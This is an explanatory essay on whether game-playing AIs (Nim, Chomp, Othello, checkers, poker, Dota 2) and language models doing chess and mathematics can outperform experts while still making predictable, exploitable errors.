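The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and a position that is bad for the opponent is good for the player who moved into it. A finished game has the value of its result. A move from p to q is a real error if −V(q) is lower than V(p).

A weak solution of a game gives each player a strategy that secures the right result from the opening position. A strong solution covers every position that legal play can reach.

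### Finding the winning move in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the table wins. Anyone can find the winning moves by writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3 =  0 1 1
4 =  1 0 0
5 =  1 0 1
     -----
     0 1 0  = 2
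```

The total has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when the total is zero, so a winning move must flip the middle digit of one heap and leave its other digits unchanged. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 does this. Flipping the middle digit of the 4 or the 5 would raise it to 6 or 7, and players cannot add counters, so this is the only winning move.

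The opponent now faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Any move changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. This continues until the first player takes the last counter.

### Why self-play programs struggle with Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis tested whether a program built like AlphaZero could learn to play Nim. Their five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, which allow only 3,840 positions. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13.

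Nim is hard for a neural network because each column of the binary sum depends on whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. One hidden heap can make it impossible to tell who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a Go board can usually make a decent guess at who is ahead. A network that has learned only part of Nim's rule therefore gains little from it, which makes gradual improvement difficult.

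Self-play adds a second problem, because early in training the programs play badly and often lose positions they should win, so the game results give the value network wrong labels. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no more accurate than chance when it has to learn parity over many digits. The search then uses the network's inaccurate evaluations and produces more bad games for it to learn from.

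Both networks did much worse as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, the policy network picked winning moves far more often than chance, but with seven it did hardly any better than chance. The value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones fell from 90% with five heaps to a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

By the sum rule, the player to move is winning in 3,456 of the 3,840 five-heap positions. So if the researchers counted each position once, even the 90% score is no better than a network would get by always predicting a win.

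In the Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2, because the two fives cancel out and 1, 3 and 2 have a nim-sum of zero. A person who knows this rule can find the move in under a minute. The policy network gave 97.4% to a different move, which loses. The value network correctly rated that move as bad, but after nearly 4.2 million simulations the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

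More search did help in another position, with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The policy network's top four moves all lose, but its confidence in them was lower. The winning move, taking all ten counters from the last heap, received 0.3% of the first 1,024 simulations and 99.1% of 4.2 million.

In the opening position with seven heaps, the search failed to settle on any of the three winning moves. (The paper lists taking seven counters from the heap of nine as one of them, but by the sum rule a player must take three. It lists the other two correctly.)

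Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every five-heap position. The tables picked winning moves about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. This is good evidence that self-play could find many of the right moves and that the network had trouble generalising from them. But the tables were no better than the value network at judging who was winning, even though this also depends on parity.

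In the second experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. The change removed parity, but it also made the game much easier in general, so this result is weaker evidence about the cause than the result with the tables.

### Champions and experts

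Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. They call it an expert if it also finds the best move in every other position that can arise. The two terms correspond to weak and strong solutions of a game.

A program can be strong and still be far from perfect. In Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, and the first player is bound to take the last one. A program that has memorised this opening move will always win when it goes first, even if it understands nothing about parity. But to play correctly from a heap of two and any number of single counters, it has to know whether that number is odd or even.

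An expert in this sense never makes a real error, so it is efficient relative to everyone, but a champion may be far from efficient in positions it can avoid. KataGo is not even a champion, because Pelrine could start from an empty board and lead it into a position where it lost a won game.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, then compared their moves with those of the two oracles. The Grundy number of a Chomp position is the smallest whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away, and it equals the size of the equivalent Nim heap. The Chomp oracle can therefore compute these numbers backward from the end of the game and find every winning bite.

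The researchers trained each kind of program three times from different random starts and collected 60 self-play games in total. They also tested the programs on positions reached by random moves. A second version of each program received extra help from the oracle during training. Its training minimised

total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × oracle loss

where the oracle loss is high if the policy network gives the oracle's best moves a low probability, and λ sets how much this counts. The program still had to play without the oracle.

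| Game | Training | Moves matching the oracle | Flawless games | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With oracle labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With oracle labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
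| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With oracle labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Chomp percentages leave out lost positions, where no move is better than another. On both rectangular boards, the programs trained only by self-play made a mistake on the first move of every game.

They did well on square boards, which have a simple winning plan. In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the first player bit off everything except the top row and the left-hand column. This left two equal arms joined at the poisoned corner, like two equal heaps in Nim. Each time the opponent bit one arm, the first player took the same bite from the other. Non-square boards lack this symmetry.

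No Connect Four game was flawless, but that adds little to the 78.5% rate of matching the oracle. The games lasted about 36 moves. If each move independently had a 78.5% chance of matching the oracle, about one game in 6,000 would be flawless. At 84.9%, it would still be only about one in 360.

The oracle labels made a large difference in Chomp. On the 10 by 11 board, the program played like a champion, keeping the first player's win in all 60 games. But it was not an expert, because it missed the winning move in six of the 35 random positions that had one.

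The network found the moves needed to win from the opening position once the oracle had supplied better training labels, so it could represent those moves, and the self-play signal had been the main obstacle to learning them. Its mistakes in random positions suggest that it had still not learned a general rule, which fits Zhou and Riis's explanation better than its success from the opening position does.

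Kong and colleagues also looked for self-play games in which a player won from a lost position, since these wrong outcomes could mislead a value network. In Connect Four, 14.4% of lost positions ended in such a win. In Chomp, where the programs did worse, the figure was only 3% to 4%. The frequency of wrong outcomes therefore cannot explain the results by itself, though fewer of them may be enough to do harm in a game that depends on parity.

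### What counts as a miss

The Connect Four program preserved the result more often than the 78.5% suggests, because the solver's score also depends on speed and the researchers counted slower wins and faster defeats as misses. *Semi-Strongly solved* points out that changing the value of the final result can change which moves are optimal.

In one complete game in the paper, the program missed the oracle's choice eight times in 39 moves. Five misses changed the result, for example by turning a win into a draw. One made a win slower, and two made a defeat faster. One game is too few to estimate the overall rate, but it suggests that a fair number of the misses did not change the result, unlike in Chomp, where every miss gave up a win.

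The program's first move in that game was an error that anyone who had memorised the best opening move could have spotted. The first player can force a win in Connect Four by starting in the centre column, but the program started in the sixth of the seven columns, which loses against perfect play.

### Were these programs superhuman?

Neither study showed that its programs could beat strong human players. Kong and colleagues define superhuman play as beating strong practical opponents or humans, but they report no such games. Their Connect Four programs trained on 14,000 games of self-play, far fewer than the million or so games that the adversary needed to beat KataGo.

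In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis says that such programs can become "competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions". Zhou and Riis rated their Nim programs only against earlier versions of the same programs, so the seven-heap program was competitive only in that sense. A person who could do the binary sum would have had a large advantage over it.

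These experiments show that improvement at self-play can hide frequent errors, and that the method behind the strongest Go programs does not reliably discover even a short exact rule. They do not give us examples of programs that are strongly superhuman but inefficient. A stronger Connect Four program might make far fewer mistakes. To learn how often a top program errs, we need an oracle for a game in which the program is already very strong.

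### Othello: a strong program's estimates against proven values

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any enemy discs caught in a straight line between two of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw, as human experts had expected. The proof relied on a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs.

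Takizawa first listed the positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and found 2,958,551 with at least one legal move. Edax evaluated each of them for ten seconds on one processor core, and for longer if the position looked close to a draw. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of these positions and used Edax's estimates to predict their values. If all the predictions were right, the opening position had to be a draw.

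All 2,587 predictions proved correct. Takizawa picked the positions to make the proof as short as possible, so this result does not suggest an error rate below about 0.12%, as it would if he had picked them at random. Proving that a player can at least draw requires only one good move for that player in each position, as long as it works against every reply. Such a proof can avoid many positions where the right answer is hard to see. It also has to establish only who wins or whether the game is drawn, so Edax could have been wrong about the margin.

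In the next stage, Takizawa had to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to prove the 2,587 predictions. He started from rough estimates made by Edax's evaluation function with at most a two-move search. Some of these were wrong, so the procedure had to find more positions to solve. He does not report how many were wrong, and the number would in any case reflect Edax's quick guesses rather than its play with a normal amount of time.

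Edax also took a long time to solve some positions that it had rated as clearly won or lost. Takizawa suggests that its evaluation function may make large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. He did not test this, but such errors would resemble KataGo's trouble with rings. A player who could recognise these positions could predict something about Edax's mistakes.

The Othello results therefore suggest that Edax plays well in fairly ordinary positions, but they do not measure how often it errs. A better test would draw positions at random from tournament games, give Edax its usual thinking time, and compare each of its moves with the proven result. Repeating the test on deliberately strange positions would show whether its errors cluster there.

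Takizawa's own program cannot lose from the opening position if the proof is sound. But he does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder, because a weak solution does not have to cover every position that could follow a blunder.

### Checkers: Chinook, Tinsley and perfect play

In 1962, a program by Arthur Samuel beat a self-described master at checkers, and people came to believe that the win had solved the game, long before anyone could prove such a claim. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) call this solving the game "publicly". They distinguish this from solving the game practically, by building the best player in the world, and provably, by dealing with all of its roughly 5 × 10^20 positions.

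Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook, developed at the University of Alberta, was the main contender for best player in the world. According to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996), its great opponent, Marion Tinsley, won outright every tournament he played after 1950 except his last, in which he tied for first with Chinook and Don Lafferty.

In a well-known story, Tinsley spotted a mistake by Chinook as soon as the program made it. Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) dates the game to 1990 and quotes Schaeffer, who was moving the pieces for the program. After one of Chinook's moves, Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." Schaeffer was sceptical, because Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and its evaluation showed an advantage. Several moves later the evaluation had fallen to even, then it favoured Tinsley, and Chinook's team eventually resigned.

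Schaeffer's account is good evidence for Tinsley's remark and what happened next, but the details are less certain. Futility Closet's *A Jump Ahead* (2014) tells the story alongside the 1992 world championship match. It says that Tinsley spoke after Chinook's tenth move and that the program resigned 26 moves later. It also claims that Schaeffer's later analysis showed Tinsley had seen 64 moves ahead to the only winning plan. If the 1990 date is right, the game was not part of that year's US championship, because Chinook and Tinsley drew all four of their games there.

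The story also doesn't prove that the move Tinsley criticised was the one that lost. Chinook might still have had a draw after it and made the losing mistake later. An oracle could settle this, but neither account mentions such a check. Tinsley did correctly predict that Chinook's estimate was too high while the program was still confident. This kind of prediction counts against epistemic efficiency, although one success does not show that he could do it systematically.

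Chinook was also not superhuman at the time. Tinsley won the 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. Chinook took the title in 1994, but Schaeffer (2019), in *World Checkers Champion*, calls the victory "bittersweet". Tinsley withdrew after only six games and died the following April. Slides from the University of Alberta record the complaint that Tinsley in his prime would have crushed the program.

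Schaeffer's team solved checkers. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (July 2007) reported their proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The solution gives a program a strategy that never loses from the opening position. *Checker is solved*, the paper announcing the result, notes that even Tinsley occasionally made losing oversights, so a perfect Chinook would have an advantage over any human.

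The Chinook of 1994 did not have the full solution, so the proof cannot show whether it was better than Tinsley. Even the perfect version might not have beaten him in a match, because every game would have been a draw if he had avoided losing mistakes.

Yudkowsky's scale lists checkers in 2007 as its example of optimal play, which is correct if optimal means getting the best guaranteed result from the opening position. The program's exploitability is then zero, so no plan like Pelrine's can beat it. But checkers, like Othello, is only weakly solved, so the program might draw a game that an opponent's blunder had made winnable. An onlooker who spotted the missed win would have found a real error, even though the program was never in danger of losing.

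## Poker and Dota 2: beating professionals while open to exploitation

A perfect checkers program can play the same moves in every game, and an opponent who knows them in advance still cannot win. Predictability is more harmful in games where players hide information from each other. A poker player who always bets heavily with strong cards and lightly with weak ones will soon lose money to anyone who notices. In such games, a player can err by doing something too often or too rarely, and a single hand may not reveal the mistake.

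### Exploitability in rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who always makes the same choice can expect, per game:

- **Paper:** 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- **Rock:** 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- **Scissors:** 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

An opponent who mixes the three choices earns an average of these figures, so no mix does better than always playing paper. The game's fair value is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 points a game.

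Many opponents would never notice. After 100 games, an opponent who always plays paper is ahead by 10 points on average, but luck typically moves the score by about 8 points either way. The expected lead takes about 280 games to reach twice the typical effect of luck. An opponent who chooses at random will break even on average, just as they would against a perfect player. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out that even a perfect player only ties on average with someone who almost always plays rock.

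The weakness here is a predictable habit. Choosing rock is never a visible mistake in any one game.

### Poker programs that had only beaten other programs

Researchers mainly tested poker AIs on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. There are four rounds of betting, in which a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. Before the deal, one player makes a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable.

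The game has about 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of the mid-2010s solved a smaller version of it. They treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet any other amount, the programs responded as if it were one of the allowed sizes.

This rounding can cost money. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets $150, but the program's strategy covers only bets of $100 and $200. If there is no more betting, calling $100 to win $200 is profitable with a hand that wins more than a third of the time, but calling $150 to win $250 requires a hand that wins more than 37.5% of the time. A program that rounds the bet down to $100 will therefore call with a hand that wins 35% of the time, and lose an average of $10 on the call.

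Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a test called local best response to find out how much such programs could lose. The tester plays ordinary hands against the program without seeing its cards. But it can ask how likely the program would be to take each action with any hand it might hold, which no human opponent would know. It then works as follows:

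1. At the start, treat all the program's possible hands as equally likely.
2. After each of its actions, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Work out the average profit from calling and from each possible bet, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. Choose the most profitable action, or fold if they all lose money.

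For example, suppose the program is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After it bets, the chance that it is strong is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the tester can beat only the weak hands, it will win 25% of the time. With $400 in the pot and $100 to pay, calling earns 0.25 × $400 − 0.75 × $100 = $25 on average, so calling is better than folding. The tester also includes the chance that the program will fold at once when it calculates the value of making its own bet.

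Like an adversary's gains in Go, the tester's winnings are a lower bound on what the program can lose.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean. They also tested Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Matches among that year's top three had all ended with margins below 24 mbb. Every program tested lost more than 3,000 mbb to the tester, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

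Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical. Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, the tester won just as much when it used only bet sizes the program was designed to handle. The tester also won far more when it only checked or called in the first two rounds, because the pot grew and the program's later mistakes cost more.

Slumbot had finished ahead of Act1 in the competition but lost about 700 mbb more to the tester. Their competition results therefore did not show which program a well-informed opponent could exploit more.

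These losses happened in actual play, against a fairly simple program. But they don't show that a human could have predicted the same errors without access to the programs' probabilities. Professionals beat Claudico, another program of that period, by 91 mbb in 2015, according to Moravčík and colleagues. That was a large margin by human standards but tiny compared with the tester's winnings, although the tester did not play Claudico.

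### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

Moravčík and colleagues' DeepStack recomputes its strategy at each decision from the actual cards and bets, so it doesn't have to round an opponent's bet. It looks a few actions ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands requested. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that these players did not specialise in the two-player game. Prizes also went only to the top three, so some of the others may have had little reason to play their best.

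The local best response test found no weakness in DeepStack, as the tester lost at every setting, by 383 to 775 mbb. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove DeepStack flawless, and Lisý and Bowling give an example of a weakness the test missed. They built a program that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. An ideal opponent restricted to the same bets could have won 90 mbb from it, but the tester, under a similar restriction, lost 536 mbb. DeepStack could therefore have had a 90 mbb weakness that the tester failed to find.

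DeepStack also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which says that its exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in its estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation per decision, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. More accurate estimates and more calculation would therefore bring it as close to perfect play as anyone liked. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and the guarantee no longer holds.

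Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, faced stronger opponents. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists in the two-player game. It beat each of them and won by an average of 147 mbb per hand overall. If the hands are treated as independent, a margin this large would be very unlikely to come from luck.

Libratus rounded opponents' bets early in a hand but calculated exact replies later. Each night it computed answers to some of the professionals' first-round bets, chosen by how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the sizes it already had answers for. An opponent who found a bet that Libratus handled badly might have lost the advantage by the next morning. Tseng and colleagues later suggested something similar for KataGo.

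The rounding was predictable, but Brown and Sandholm do not report that the professionals made money from it. They calculated exploitability only in smaller versions of poker, where replying to the exact bet instead of a rounded one reduced it by more than a factor of ten. In the full game, the amount Libratus could theoretically lose through any remaining weakness is unknown.

Brown and Sandholm also describe a change that can help a program in matches while making it easier to exploit. An early version of Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, by 8 mbb. After they removed some of its least likely actions, it won by 18 mbb. Both results could have been luck, but Brown and Sandholm say such changes generally help against opponents that don't adapt. The change also makes the program more predictable, and the version of Libratus that played the professionals did not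 use it in the last two betting rounds.

| Program | Against professionals | Against other programs | Lower bound on possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | No match reported | Competition entrant | 4,789 mbb |
| Slumbot (2016) | No match reported | Second in 2016 | 4,020 mbb |
| Act1 (2016) | No match reported | Third in 2016 | 3,302 mbb |
| Claudico | Lost by 91 mbb | – | Not tested |
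| DeepStack | Won by 492 mbb | – | None found |
| Libratus | Won by 147 mbb | Beat the 2016 winner by 63 mbb | Not measured in the full game |

The programs with the largest known weaknesses were therefore not the ones that had beaten professionals. A poker program can have a good record against other programs and still be extremely exploitable, but neither DeepStack nor Libratus is a proven example of a superhuman program with a weakness that people can use.

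### Learning to exploit a copy of AlphaZero

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker. Timbers and colleagues instead trained adversaries, a method that could work in other games too. They first tested it on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. The adversaries found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true exploitability.

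In Leduc poker, they also matched a nearly perfect program against a weak one trained by a standard method. The nearly perfect program won 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won, while the adversary's result was equivalent to 93%. A nearly perfect player protects itself but doesn't look for an opponent's faults, so even a match against one can fail to reveal most of a program's exploitability.

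Timbers and colleagues then trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go. In chess, the adversary learned to beat a version from early in training but not later ones. It may have failed against the later versions because it never beat them and so had no wins to learn from. Even the final chess program was far from superhuman, as it could beat Stockfish only up to level 5.

The Go adversary succeeded however much the program searched, although the adversary learned more slowly when the program searched more. It used the same kind of passing trick as the first adversary against KataGo. In one position, the program's network rated passing as a certain win. Its search eventually lowered this estimate to 0.23, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. But the program chose moves by how often it had examined them, and by then it had examined passing so many times that it still passed.

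As with KataGo, passing was an error under the computer's scoring rules but would not look like a mistake under human rules. Anyone who had seen the trick could have predicted the pass. The researchers had tested the program's strength only against two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, so they had not shown that it was superhuman.

### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and weaker computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy base. Players can see only the areas near their team's units and buildings.

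OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played a simplified game with one hero on each side. In August 2017, it beat the professional Dendi on stage. OpenAI's *Dota 2* reports that the program had gone undefeated that week against many top professionals, including the world's best one-against-one player. OpenAI then let people at the tournament try to beat it any way they liked. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes the three winning tactics they found over more than 1,000 games.

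The first was to lure the bot's creeps around the map, so that the player's own creeps met less resistance and gradually wore down the bot's tower. The second was to buy two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, and use the extra speed to kill the bot's hero early. The third, which took a lot of skill, was to land several of the hero's attacks in quick succession at the very start.

When players lured the creeps, spectators could see the bot lose its tower without responding sensibly. This mistake was also predictable, since the same trick worked again. The item tactic exploited a predictable habit too, but the bot's error was harder to see. The third tactic is weaker evidence of a specific fault, because players who used it also had to outplay the bot in a direct fight.

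### OpenAI Five against the champions and the public

OpenAI Five, the later program for full teams, learned from ten months of self-play. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. A team would beat an equal opponent 2–0 one time in four, but Irpan (2019) notes that the program had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. Against equal opponents, it would win all eight games by luck only one time in 256. Irpan also notes that OG was ranked only about eleventh at the time.

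The games used restricted rules. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use certain items that let one player control several units. Hand-written code, not the neural network, decided the order in which the program bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items. The program received all the visible information at once, while humans have to click around the map to find it.

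OpenAI Five's results show superhuman play only in a restricted version of Dota 2, with a limited pool of heroes. OpenAI (2019) had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier bot, so it opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April to see whether they could beat the new program too. Irpan expected someone to find a trick it couldn't handle. The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. But Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those games, the win rate was 99.0%.

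Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once, and one of them won ten games, nearly a quarter of its losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three in a row. That would give the 29 teams at least 44 wins, more than the program's total losses. GamesBeat seems to include the ten-win team among the three, which fits the total better.

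How the repeat winners beat the program is poorly documented. The people who beat it had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, when about 5,000 was already the 95th percentile, so they may simply have played well. But the program did not learn during the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so a team that found a good tactic could keep using it. One team won ten times, which suggests that it could predict something about the program's play.

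OpenAI Five may have been weak against pulling, in which players lure creeps off their normal path. According to an article quoted by Galdorf in the forum thread *OpenAI bot crushes Dota 2 champions*, it never learned this technique, or how to respond to it, in self-play. If so, it responded to pulling with a predictable mistake that human experts could recognize. The quotation doesn't show that pulling won any of the 42 games.

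Berner and colleagues report that earlier versions of the Dota 2 program favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and fell far behind when opponents avoided those fights. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind.

The final version of OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions but was still highly exploitable, since a second program that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 won more than 98% of its games against it. The second program learned by self-play to play better in general rather than to find its predecessor's faults, and its wins do not reveal an error that a human could have seen or predicted.

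## Language models: expert results and elementary errors in one system

OpenAI Five could play only one game. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. The same model may therefore do expert work on one task and fail at another that looks much easier. That alone would not make it "strongly superhuman but not efficient", because it might still be weaker than human experts at both tasks.

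### Chess by hand and with a home-made engine

In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues had eight language models play chess against Stockfish over 20 rounds of practice. The models' networks stayed the same throughout. After each round, each model reviewed its training games, with mistakes marked by a stronger setting of Stockfish, and wrote notes and computer programs to use in later rounds.

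One of the eight was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Before any practice, it chose its moves without running code to look ahead. In one game as Black, it moved its queen to d7 on move 11 after very little reasoning. Stockfish immediately took a pawn, then captured a knight and went on to win the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a chess engine in the first round of practice. By round 18, its notes included an instruction to start the engine first. In another game as Black against the same setting of Stockfish, the engine chose every move and gave checkmate on move 42. It looked only about four or five turns ahead, but it rejected any move that would allow an immediate checkmate if it had an alternative.

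These two games are only illustrations. Across all the test games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from nearly 0% to 36.9% when it used an engine it had written. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, reached 73.3%, also with its own engine. But the researchers had limited Stockfish to levels 3 to 8 out of 20 and to 20,000 positions per move, so the experiment doesn't show that any of these models exceeds human experts at chess, with or without an engine.

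Some of the errors were still predictable, in one case from GPT-5.5's own files. From round 5 onward, its notes and code included a warning against capturing a certain pawn early with the knight. But its program looked up prepared opening moves before it ran those checks, and one of the prepared moves was that capture. It played the capture again in round 20, which worsened its position by more than two and a half pawns, and it lost the game.

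GPT-5.6 Luna had been losing games by using up its allowance of calls to the model, so its notes included a rule to save calls by playing the first legal move on the list. In one game, following this rule gave away a knight on move 3 and allowed checkmate after move 13.

GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs could also be very narrow. After its engine made a bad queen move on move 3 of a training game, the model added that exact position to a list of moves to avoid. The engine then played that position correctly, but later versions repeated the mistake when the researchers removed the entry. The fix covered one position without improving the engine's play in general, much as KataGo learned to survive particular rings.

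Language models generally seem to struggle to judge chess positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that six models usually contradicted their own evaluation of a pawnless position after the board was rotated 180 degrees.

### What "jagged" means

People usually call such uneven ability "jagged". The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues in which some of the 758 consultants used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished more of the work and did it better. On a task the researchers designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

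The frontier in the title is the line between the tasks an AI can do and those it can't. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, later popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solve very hard problems and fail at simple ones.

A jagged model could be worse than experts at every task and still be much closer to them on some tasks than on others. To count as strongly superhuman but not efficient, a model must both outperform experts and make predictable errors in the same domain.

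So it matters how broadly we define the domain. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is clearly a weakness at Go, but a language model that blunders at chess may be no worse at proving theorems. Calling the model inefficient at "reasoning" would treat chess and theorem proving as one domain, and by that standard almost any two tasks would count as one.

### Mathematics at the level of experts and beyond

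The best candidates for strongly superhuman ability in language models come from mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems with definite answers that a computer can check, and its hardest section is Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4's 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. In July 2025, the best score on an earlier version of the set was about 5%.

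Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, had revised the collection in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of its problems, so even the answer key to a mathematics test can be unreliable. The score also doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of mathematicians, because it compares Astra with the key, not with mathematicians who had the same problems and time.

Unsolved problems are a better test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes ten results as solutions to long-standing open problems or substantial progress on them. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The missing citations weaken the claim that Astra got further than the specialists on its own, though they don't make the proofs wrong.

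On 6 October, OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased, unnamed model, so errors in them are not evidence about Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

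If most of these proofs are correct, the model has done something no single mathematician could do, because the problems come from so many different fields. It is less clear whether the model exceeds the specialists in any one field, because nobody gave those specialists the same problems and comparable time, and some of the problems may have received little attention before.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific that they suspected the model had posed them itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands.

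### Errors in the manuscripts

When OpenAI published the manuscripts, it warned that some of the unchecked results could contain errors. A result counted as checked if a person or the model had rewritten its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated a central argument in that manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or citations in others.

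Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's later article credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that it found the errors in an internal audit. Infobae adds that other papers needed corrections for errors that had invalidated their conclusions.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in that first day, 2.4% of the total. The share that are wrong could be higher or lower, because some of the revisions were minor and experts had read only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

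A wrong sign is an elementary error in that a student could understand it once someone points it out, but finding it in a long research manuscript is much harder. In the terms used for Go, an expert who checked the argument could see the error, but nobody is known to have predicted it.

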